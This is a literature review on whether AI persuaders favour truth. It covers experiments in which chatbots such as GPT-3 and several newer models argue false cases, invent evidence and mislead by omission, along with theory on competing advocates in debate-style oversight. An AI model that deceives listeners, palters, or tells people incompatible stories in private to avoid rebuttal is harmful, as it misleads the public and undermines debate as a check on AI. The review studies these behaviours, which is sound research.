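Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one about immigration and the other about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4's arguments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. The tailored messages were worded differently from the generic ones but made much the same core arguments. Salvi and colleagues suspect that personalisation works by changing which issues come up. If so, these experiments barely tested it.

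The most favourable results come from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had ChatGPT match its messages to readers' personality, politics or moral values, and found benefits in marketing, political appeals and health messages. However, some of their outcomes, such as how persuasive readers found a message and how much they would pay or donate, don't measure a change of opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and opinion change as separate outcomes for this reason. It cites charity experiments in which changing a chatbot's style affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

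Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) covers two studies of appeals for donations. Tailored appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones. An advocate with unreliable data about the listener might do better to use a generic argument.

### Longer conversations and stored memory

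In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic. Two-thirds of them argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which took the opposite side, while the rest read a statement of the opposing view. In half of the conversations, GPT-4o had the person's demographic details, general opinions, self-description and initial argument on the topic.

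People who read the statement moved by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Those who argued with a plain chatbot moved by 0.87 points and those who argued with a personalised one moved by 0.93, but neither increase is distinguishable from chance. The measure counts movement in either direction, so it includes people who hardened their original view.

The chatbots moved much further than the people did. After the conversation, the plain models' stated positions had shifted by 1.19 points and the personalised models' by 1.48, usually towards the listener. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides. For the people, that conclusion rests on a difference of 0.06. It is more plausible for the models, although with just over 80 conversations in each group, the difference could still be chance. If personalisation does make a model more likely to give way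 to its listener, that would be a serious defect in an advocate, since the tenants would gain nothing from its concessions.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss their personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

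After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off. By the last day the gap had narrowed considerably. There was also some sign that people's disclosure of personal information grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, which would give an advocate more to use in each session. But these chatbots gave advice and had no assigned side to defend, so the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion.

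Engineers are already designing systems that tailor arguments to persuade a particular listener. *MERIT* (2026) describes one that records which strategies have worked on a user and how that user tends to make concessions, so it can adapt over several years of conversations. Its developers evaluated it on a dataset of such interactions, which can show whether its replies suit the user but not whether they would change a real person's mind.

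### Messages the opponent never sees

The average gain from personalisation is a poor guide to how much it matters in a contest, because these experiments had no opposing advocate. Only the listener could challenge the argument, whether it was tailored or generic.

In a contest, the tenants' advocate can start splitting the files in half only after it hears the agency's false total of 900. If the agency's advocate instead gives that total to each citizen in a private chat, the tenants' advocate never gets the chance. Lying may be harder than refuting a lie, but only when the other side knows what the lie was.

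A private advocate can also tell different people incompatible things. It could tell homeowners that the new system refuses more doubtful claims than the old one, and tell claimants that it refuses fewer. The two groups would have little reason to tell each other what they had heard. In a public debate, the tenants' advocate could point out the contradiction, so the agency would have to choose one version and defend it in front of everyone.

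*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (2026) raises a similar concern about medical information. A search engine ranks sources, whereas a chatbot merges them into one account and adapts it to the user. The article argues that the chatbot's omissions and goals are harder to inspect than the order of search results.

The harm comes more from arguing in private than from tailoring the argument. Even a chatbot with no data about its listeners says something different in every conversation, because people ask it different things. Tailoring does less harm when the opponent is present. If two advocates argue in front of the same citizen, each can fit its case to her, but each also hears what the other tells her. Tailoring may even help the side that is right, since its advocate can address whatever she has misunderstood. Salvi and colleagues suggest using personalised messages this way to counter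 disinformation.

The city could make the agency publish its advocate's conversations. An AI system could read 100,000 transcripts, which no tenants' group could do by hand. But the transcripts would reveal claimants' circumstances, and a correction published a week later might not reach the people who heard the original claim. Bringing the second advocate into each conversation would remove the delay, if citizens would sit through a longer argument. The agency would still have files on each claimant that the tenants' group lacked. Judging by the British experiments, that advantage is worth less than a point, although those chatbots worked from survey answers, not the listener's benefit record.

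## Does a false case persuade as well as a true one?

When an advocate talks to each citizen in private, nobody else is there to catch its lies. How well lying works then depends on whether people find a false case as convincing as a true one. Listeners in the British persuasion experiments mostly failed to notice inaccurate claims, but those experiments were about policies with no correct answer. Several teams have since had the same persuader argue both true and false cases, using news headlines, quiz questions and conspiracy theories.

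### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 Americans and 23,840 ratings. Each participant saw 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, and rated each one from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether the statement was true, and they could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only this verdict, while the others also saw reasons for it. Half of the verdicts were wrong, but the researchers revealed this only at the end.

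GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, generated the reasons. The researchers had it argue both sides of every statement by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". They ranked the results by relevance, checked them by hand, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines and 28 trivia items.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 589 people who rated headlines. The table shows average ratings after the AI feedback, calculated from the researchers' regression.

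| AI feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with reasons | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with reasons | 2.64 | 2.36 |

People who read GPT-3's deceptive explanations ended up rating false headlines slightly higher than true ones, and their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than before they got any feedback. Most of the damage came from the wrong verdicts rather than the explanations. When people saw verdicts without explanations, they rated true headlines 1.94 points above false ones if the verdicts were right, but only 0.22 points above if they were wrong.

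On trivia questions, adding deceptive reasons to a wrong verdict did not make it detectably more persuasive. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have little stake in trivia and will accept an answer without an argument. If so, an advocate may not need a good case on obscure points, such as how a benefits system weighs one of its several hundred facts.

One of the preprint's figures mislabels a sample trivia item. It marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The labels are correct in the preprint's full list of statements, so the mistake seems to be confined to the figure. None of the main results depend on trivia.

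A bigger problem is that the comparison behind the preprint's title, which says deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones, favours deception. Danry and colleagues measured how far each explanation moved people's ratings in either direction. Deceptive explanations moved them 0.29 points further for false headlines and 0.40 points further for true ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and because people were partly right to begin with, deceptive explanations had more room to move their ratings. Subtracting the average movement from the final ratings suggests that people started at about 2.0 for false headlines. An honest explanation could lower that by only one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. Honest explanations moved people about two-fifths of the way they could go, and deceptive ones less than a quarter. For true headlines,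 which started at around 3.3, deceptive explanations moved people further both in points and as a share of the possible movement.

Some of the honest explanations were also weak. To show that Anthony Fauci had not won the Nobel Peace Prize, GPT-3 wrote that Barack Obama had won it in 2009. A better model would presumably argue more convincingly for both true and false claims.

### Do careful thinking and logic protect people?

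The participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Earlier research had linked high scores with skill at spotting fake news, but Danry and colleagues found no clear sign that people with higher scores resisted deceptive feedback better. The test had only three questions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, and the explanation may have made them feel well informed.

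Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and GPT-3's deceptive case for it was that the organisation was launching a national bus tour. Even if it were, that wouldn't make the headline true, so the explanation is invalid. Compared with honest explanations, deceptive ones left belief in false headlines about 0.92 points higher when they were valid and about 0.57 points higher when they were invalid.

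That result rests on only 11 false headlines, four of which had a valid deceptive explanation, and the researchers found no such protection for true headlines or trivia. Checking an argument's logic also doesn't reveal a false premise. One true headline was that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. GPT-3's deceptive explanation was that the House had passed no such bill. This is logical, so readers could reject it only if they knew or looked up what the House did. Teaching people to spot illogical arguments, as Danry and colleagues recommend, might help citizens against a careless advocate, but not against one that reasons correctly from invented refusal rates.

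### Steering people through a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used live conversations instead of prepared text. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who was paid for persuading them. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz-takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

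People working alone got 70.2% of the answers right. This rose to 78.0% when a human argued for the right answer and fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong one. With Claude arguing instead, the figures were 82.4% and 55.1%, so the better persuader changed accuracy more in both directions. In a follow-up experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, people working alone scored 75.3%. This rose by 8.3 points when the model argued for the right answer and fell by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one.

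Truth has a sizeable advantage after adjusting for how many answers would have been right anyway. Claude in effect corrected 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled only 22% of those that would have been right. Without this adjustment, falsehood seems to come out ahead because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a group that is already 70% right has more room to get worse than to get better.

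Even so, the advantage may come from what people already knew rather than from the quality of the true case. Suppose that 40 of every 100 quiz-takers know the answer and can't be persuaded otherwise. The other 60 guess, and half of them guess right, which gives the 70% in the experiment. Claude's gain of 12 points then means that it won over 12 of the 30 people who had guessed wrong. Its loss of 15 points means that it misled 15 of the 30 who had guessed right. Among the guessers, the false case would have done slightly better. Nobody measured how many people were guessing, so the figures fit either interpretation, but citizens judging the benefits dispute are probably more like the guessers.

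Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often. Liu and colleagues found that people complied more often with persuaders who used such words. This is only a correlation, but if confident language persuades people, it can help a liar as much as an honest advocate.

The quiz-takers did learn from experience. Claude's success with wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no clear decline. Quiz-takers followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time, but only 60.5% of the time once they had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers. Human persuaders did not lose trust in this way. Liu and colleagues had not planned all of these analyses in advance, but the results suggest that an AI advocate can damage its reputation by lying. Listeners have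 to know some of the answers already for this to happen, so a citizen who can't check any of the agency's figures would have no reason to lose trust in its advocate.

### Conspiracy theories argued from both sides

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs. In the study, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their reasons with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) showed that the method also works on people who think they are talking to a person, so it does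 not depend on the authority of a machine.

Those experiments did not show that a true case persuades better than a false one, because the chatbot argued only against conspiracy theories. Nobody knew how well the same method would have worked in favour of them.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and told it that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against the theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

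This is the fairest of these comparisons because people started near the middle of the scale, with an average rating of 55 in the first experiment, so the true and false cases had roughly equal room to move them. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1. The standard version raised it by 11.9 and lowered it by 12.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the intervals around them make an average truth advantage of more than about four points unlikely.

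The experiments had no control group, so part of each change in belief could be drift that would have happened anyway. If belief tends to fall slightly when people rate it a second time, the false case was more persuasive than it appears. Costello and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs, which makes a large drift unlikely.

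The true case had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the true case, against their theory, moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the false case for it. The false case tended to persuade more people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the true case led a smaller number to largely give it up. If citizens vote on whether a system is biased, a large shift in a few people may matter less than small shifts in many who are close to undecided.

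Participants did not seem to notice they were hearing falsehoods. They rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and rated the chatbot arguing for it as more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suspect this was partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat plausible, so the chatbot arguing for the theory was agreeing with them.

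They repeated the test with four newer models. Three of them mostly followed the instruction to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Share of claims false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

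The model that made the fewest false claims raised belief most, and the one that made the most raised it least. Three models are too few to show that lying backfires, but these results give no reason to think that an advocate gains by making up as much as possible.

In the same experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2. Arguments for the theory raised the share willing to post in its favour by less than nine points for each of the three models in the table, and each of those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, perhaps because being wrong could embarrass them.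 If the same holds for real posts, a false rumour about the benefits system could convince many people but spread slowly.

### Limiting the advocate to accurate statements

In another experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The team had not registered this experiment separately and describes its results as exploratory.

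Part of the improvement came from the model failing to promote the theory it was assigned, which happened in about 15% of those conversations. Often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was nearly two-thirds as large as before. The truth still had a small advantage of about three points in those conversations, which was only just statistically significant.

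Most of what the chatbot said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate even without the restriction. It could mislead by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Costello and colleagues found that even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. A rule against false statements would therefore not stop the agency's advocate from misleading citizens by omission.

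The fourth of the newer models, GPT-5.2, went further than the accuracy instruction required, even though the researchers had told it that it could invent evidence. It argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against it in most of the rest. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were meant to hear the case in favour. So developers can build a model that strongly favours the truth, at least on questions where the model can identify what is true. But each side in a contest chooses its own advocate, so an agency with something to hide would avoid a model like this and could use one of the other three.

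### Adding a reply

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected what the chatbot had told people in conversations promoting a conspiracy theory. They told participants that they had probably heard false claims, and a second chatbot then rebutted those claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the test of newer models, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation but stayed persuaded by that case, so the correction didn't simply undo whatever people had heard last.

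The second chatbot's task was much easier than winning a debate. The researchers vouched for its correction, it had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and the first chatbot could not reply. In the benefits dispute, each advocate will accuse the other of misleading the public, and nobody will tell the citizens which is right.

All of these experiments used paid American volunteers, and the conversations usually lasted about ten minutes or less. Many participants did not know which side their partner had to argue, or that it had been given a side. A debate judge knows that each advocate has been given a side, and so may be harder to persuade, but has equal reason to distrust both. If a false case persuades undecided people about as well as a true one when nobody replies, then in a debate between equally skilled advocates, the one with the true case can have an advantage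 only if true claims are easier to defend or false ones are easier to attack.

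## In theory, when does competition between advocates bring out the truth?

Long before chatbots existed, economists studied when a true case is easier to defend, using models of lawyers, lobbyists and sellers who each want a decision to go their way. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such people brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough, depending on how well the judge reasons and how far the advocates' interests conflict. They assumed that advocates can withhold evidence but cannot forge it, which is called verifiable disclosure.

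### Hiding evidence without forging it

Suppose an independent auditor scores the benefits system's fairness from 1 (badly biased) to 5 (fair) and gives the report only to the agency. Every score is equally likely. The agency can publish the report or stay silent, but it cannot alter the score. The citizens try to guess the score, and the agency wants their guess to be as high as possible.

If the citizens treat silence as no news, they guess 3, the average, so the agency publishes a 4 or a 5 and hides a 1 or a 2. But citizens who realise this will infer that silence means 3 or less, which averages 2. The agency would then rather publish a 3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so it would rather publish a 2 as well, and silence can only mean a 1. Economists call this unravelling. Sceptical citizens always learn the score, even from a single advocate that would like to mislead them.

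The citizens need to know a lot for this to work. Milgrom and Roberts require a judge who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the facts at issue and the advocate's preferences. If the audit might never have taken place, for example, the agency could be silent because it has nothing to disclose. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) shows that judges are more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure when they expect the advocate to have more evidence. So citizens have more reason to suspect an omission by an agency with several hundred facts about each claimant than by a tenants' group with a folder of letters.

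Suppose instead that citizens never ask what silence means and guess 3 whenever they hear nothing, but the tenants' advocate also has a copy of the report. It benefits from a low guess, so it publishes the report if the score is 1 or 2, and the agency, which benefits from a high guess, publishes it if the score is 4 or 5. If the score is 3, both can stay silent and the citizens still guess correctly. These unsophisticated citizens are never wrong, because whenever their guess would be too high or too low, one of the advocates gains by correcting it.

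Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also protect a judge who wants what is best for the advocates themselves, such as an official dividing a grant between two charities. If she is about to make a choice that is worse for the charities overall, at least one of them would do better under the right choice, so it has a reason to show her the evidence.

Competition does not help if the advocates' interests are too similar. If the second advocate works for the company that sold the agency its system, it also wants a high guess, and both will hide a 1 or a 2. Even opponents can share an interest. Suppose the citizens can keep the system, bring back human caseworkers or abolish the benefit. The agency and the tenants disagree about the first two options, but both oppose abolition and would withhold any evidence for it. In such cases, the citizens need to be sceptical as well as hear from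 both sides.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested unravelling with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. Each sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or stayed silent, and a receiver guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In the competitive version, the receiver faced two senders with separate numbers and chose the one she preferred. The chosen sender then had a 75% chance of being the one paid.

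| Number drawn | Lone senders who revealed it | Competing senders who revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should have revealed it. Competition brought senders closer to doing so, but it did not make receivers more sceptical. Lone senders hid numbers that averaged 1.85, and receivers guessed 2.29. With competition, the hidden numbers averaged 1.62, and receivers still guessed 2.23. Receivers earned more overall with competition because senders hid less. However, Sheth's senders competed like shops trying to attract a customer. Each had a separate number and could not expose the other's, so the experiment did not test the protection that citizens get when two opponents hold the same report.

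### What changes when advocates can lie

If the advocates can instead announce any score they like, the agency says 5 and the tenants say 1, whatever the report contains. The citizens hear the same two numbers every time, so they can do no better than guess 3, which is right one time in five. More careful reasoning would not help, because if citizens began to trust a particular announcement, the advocate that benefited from it would make it every time.

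Real advocates fall between these two cases, since they can lose money or reputation by lying. But the chatbots in the persuasion experiments could make false claims without listeners noticing, which puts them closer to the case in which lying has no penalty than to the one in which nobody can forge evidence. The 2018 debate proposal is meant to make claims verifiable by narrowing a dispute until it depends on a single file that the judge can open.

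### Choosing what to find out

Advocates can also influence what evidence exists, for example by choosing the auditor. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies advocates who decide what information to produce. It shows that, in general, competition has no consistent effect on how much they reveal, and it identifies the condition under which competing advocates always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each advocate acting alone must be able to raise what the judge knows to any higher level that the advocates could reach together. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) assumes that every advocate can run any test it likes, and finds that more competition then tends to produce more information.

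The benefits dispute would not meet this condition if the agency alone could open the files. The guarantee is also modest, because competing advocates only have to reveal as much as colluding advocates would, which might be very little.

Wu and Ye's (2021) experiment, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a simple version of this theory on 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box with three red balls and seven blue ones, and a receiver earned money for guessing its colour correctly. A sender, who had not seen the ball either, earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender could choose a perfect detector, no detector, or a biased one that always reported red for a red ball but also reported red for a blue ball 20% of the time.

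The biased detector shows "red" 44% of the time, and the ball is red in 68% of those cases. The receiver should therefore believe it, so the sender wins 44% of the time instead of the 30% expected with a perfect detector. Nobody has lied, and the receiver knows about the bias. An agency could do the same by commissioning an audit that a fair system always passes and a biased system sometimes passes.

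In the competitive version, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue, and had a detector biased towards blue. If both senders use their biased detectors and the reports conflict, the ball is blue 70% of the time, so the receiver should believe the second sender. The first sender then wins only 24% of the time, less than the 30% from using a perfect detector. So in theory, the first sender should use the perfect detector, and the receiver should always be right.

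Receivers guessed correctly 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two. First senders chose the biased detector less often when they had an opponent, but they still chose it more than any other. Nearly three-quarters of the extra information came from the second sender's detector, and only about a quarter came from better behaviour by the first sender. Wu and Ye point out that second senders and receivers sometimes made mistakes, so first senders earned about as much from the biased detector as from the perfect one. Competition gives an advocate little reason to be honest if its opponent often fails to reply when it could.

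### Competing AI systems

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply similar reasoning to AI companies. A user called Alice consults several AI systems that know things she doesn't. Each wants to influence what she does, and none has quite the same aims as she does. For competition to protect her, her interests have to lie roughly within the mix of theirs. In symbols, let U₁, U₂ and so on measure how much each system likes an outcome. There must be weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

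w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

is within a small margin ε of Alice's own utility, whatever she does and whatever the facts turn out to be.

Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs and two systems. Both systems want the patient to recover, but each also gets a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If the systems' interests are weighted equally, the combined bonus is the same whichever drug she chooses, so only the patient's recovery, which is also her aim, affects the choice. If there is also a third drug with no sponsor, prescribing it earns neither system a bonus, so both may prefer that she overlook it. The agency and the tenants likewise share an interest in hiding evidence for abolition.

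Collina and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, Alice does at least as well, to within 2ε, as she would with a single system that shared her aims perfectly. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, where no system can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof assumes that a perfectly aligned system could teach her the best action. Any of the competing systems could then do the same, and she would act on the information in the same way whichever system supplied it. In equilibrium, no system would gain by doing this, so a weighted average of their interests wouldn't rise either. That average is approximately Alice's own interest, so she can't have much to gain from a perfectly aligned system. The same reasoning applies to the official dividing a grant.

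The theorem requires Alice to know how each system responds to whatever she might say, start with the correct probabilities, update them perfectly and choose the best questions to ask. Collina and colleagues also prove versions that require less of her. In one, Alice only tells the systems how good each action looks to her as the conversation goes on, and she sometimes picks a slightly worse action, but she still has to work out those values correctly. In another, she tries out every system and then uses only the one that serves her best. Someone choosing a navigation app could do that, but it isn't possible for citizens who never find out whether the benefits system was biased.

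The condition also excludes the purest kind of contest, in which each advocate seeks a fixed verdict whatever the truth is. The agency's advocate seeks a verdict of "fair" and the tenants' advocate seeks "biased", while a citizen wants the correct one. No mix of two aims that ignore the truth can match an aim that depends on it. The closest mix is off by half the difference in value between a right verdict and a wrong one, which is too large an error for the theorem to guarantee anything. The doctor is better off because both systems' aims give some weight to the patient's interests. Advocates whose aims ignore the truth may still reveal it for other reasons, as theory predicts for Wu and Ye's senders, but this theorem doesn't show that they will.

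To see whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues compared people's answers to opinion polls with those of language models. A mix of models matched people's answers better than any single model. This is mildly encouraging, but poll answers don't reveal what a model's developer would like it to hide.

#### Many users and partial knowledge

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims. If companies can treat each user differently, a version of the same condition protects every user in every equilibrium. If each company has to offer everyone the same system, users can learn essentially nothing in some equilibria. A company may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though this hurts everyone else. A stronger condition, with some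 further assumptions, restores the guarantee.

Users in this theory know how each system behaves towards them and can switch to another. A citizen who talks privately to the agency's chatbot usually has no idea what it would have told her if the facts had been different, so the theory doesn't contradict the concern that private, tailored messages let an advocate mislead people where its opponent can't hear.

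In Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, each advocate sees only its own part of the facts, like two sellers who each know the quality of their own product but not the other's. Suppose each product independently has a 50% chance of being good. The buyer chooses the one more likely to be good, but buys neither if both are more likely to be bad than good. If both sellers are honest and the buyer picks at random when both products are good, each seller makes a sale 37.5% of the time.

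Now suppose one seller also describes nine out of ten bad products as good. A product this seller calls good is still good 53% of the time, so the buyer accepts it whenever the other seller admits to having a bad product. The exaggerating seller makes a sale 47.5% of the time, so honesty is not an equilibrium. Teja and colleagues show that if the buyer always takes whichever option looks best, honesty is an equilibrium only under certain prior beliefs.

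The buyer can fix this by committing to a rule before the sellers decide what to say. In this example, she could refuse to buy any product unless she is certain it is good. Sellers then gain nothing by exaggerating, and she loses nothing as long as both are honest. But she has to stick to her rule even when the best product on offer has a 53% chance of being good. Teja and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists whatever the buyer's prior beliefs are, though it may involve random choices. Courts do something similar when they exclude unreliable evidence that might well be true.

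### Same facts, competing stories

All of these theories assume that judges interpret evidence correctly once they have it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) drop this assumption in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their theory, everyone already has the same evidence, and advocates compete to explain it. Listeners adopt whichever of the advocates' explanations makes the known facts most likely, and don't come up with their own.

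Schwartzstein and Sunderam use the example of an entrepreneur, but the same numbers can be applied to the benefits system. Suppose it failed the first two of its five annual audits and passed the last three. In truth, its chance of passing was the same every year. The agency's advocate says that a software update fixed the system after the second audit. Before seeing any results, the citizens consider every chance of passing, from 0 to 100%, equally likely.

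| Account | Probability of this record | Forecast for the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed (true) | 1.7% | 57% chance of passing |
| An update fixed the system (false) | 8.3% | 80% chance of passing |

If θ is the chance of passing, two failures followed by three passes have probability (1 − θ)²θ³. The first probability is the average of this over all values of θ, which is 1/60. In the false account, the failures and the passes have separate chances of passing, so (1 − θ)² and θ³ are averaged separately. Their averages are 1/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12. Each forecast is the number of passes plus one, divided by the number of audits plus two. This gives 4/7 if all five audits count and 4/5 if only the last three do.

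The false account fits five times better than the true one, so the citizens believe it. In this form of judge exploitation, the advocate has an unfair advantage because it chose the date of the update after seeing the results, and the citizens in this theory don't allow for that.

#### Why opposing stories cancel out

An explanation that fits the facts very well can't change people's minds very much. By Bayes' rule, belief in a possibility is multiplied by the probability of the facts if that possibility is true, divided by the overall probability of the facts. The first probability can't be more than 1. So if an explanation raises someone's belief that a system is fair from 20% to 50%, a factor of 2.5, the overall probability of the facts under that explanation can be at most 1/2.5, or 40%. An explanation that makes the facts certain can't change anyone's belief at all.

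Competition favors explanations that fit the evidence well. If the agency's explanation makes people more optimistic, the tenants can beat it with one that fits better, and the agency can do the same to theirs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that if listeners will consider any explanation, two opposed advocates leave them with their initial beliefs. In the audit example, the citizens' forecast ends up at 50%. The winning explanation might be that these five results were bound to happen whether or not the system is any good, so they are no evidence about the next one.

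Competition still helps in this case. The correct forecast is 57%, so citizens are 7 points off after hearing both sides, compared with 23 after hearing the story about the update. But competition cancels strong evidence as well as weak. If the system had passed 18 of 20 audits, the correct forecast would be 86%, and two opposed advocates would still bring citizens back to 50%. Real listeners won't consider every possible explanation, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam give an example in which restricting the explanations makes competition cancel only part of the evidence.

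An honest advocate might do better by oversimplifying. In the five-audit example, an agency whose listeners will consider any account could raise the forecast to 99% if its opponent offered only the true one. Another account also leads to the correct belief but fits the record 29 times better than the truth does, because it makes the results look less random than they were. If the opponent could use accounts like that, the agency could raise the forecast only to 76%. An AI advocate that always admits how much of a record is due to chance would be at a disadvantage.

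More data may not help either. Facts with only one reasonable interpretation limit what an advocate can plausibly claim, but ambiguous facts give it more material. The agency's several hundred facts about each claimant would allow an enormous number of stories, and an AI system could test many more of them against the facts than a human lawyer could. In this theory, private messages make matters worse because an advocate can tell each listener the story that fits what that listener already believes. Personalisation protected Collina and colleagues' users because those users could work out how much weight to give a biased system's answers, which these listeners can't do.

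#### Testing the theory with investors

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory with people playing investors and financial advisers. Both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the last ten years, and knew that it had changed its chief executive once. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and how likely success had been before and after it. Some advisers earned more if investors were optimistic, some if they were pessimistic, and others if they were accurate. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had.

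Barron and Fries found that biased advisers moved investors away from the truth, even when both sides knew the adviser had no extra information. Stories that fitted the record better were more persuasive, and advisers adjusted the details of their stories to improve the fit. When investors had to choose between the true account and an adviser's story, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time, so the truth had almost no advantage. The researchers also tried three ways of protecting investors, but none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

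When advisers faced a rival story that fitted the record better, they improved the fit of their own stories and made less biased claims about the future. This agrees with the theory, but it doesn't show that two opposed advisers would cancel out the evidence completely, because the experimenters controlled how good the rival story was. A ten-year record of successes and failures is also much simpler than a public dispute, where people may reject a story for reasons other than its fit.

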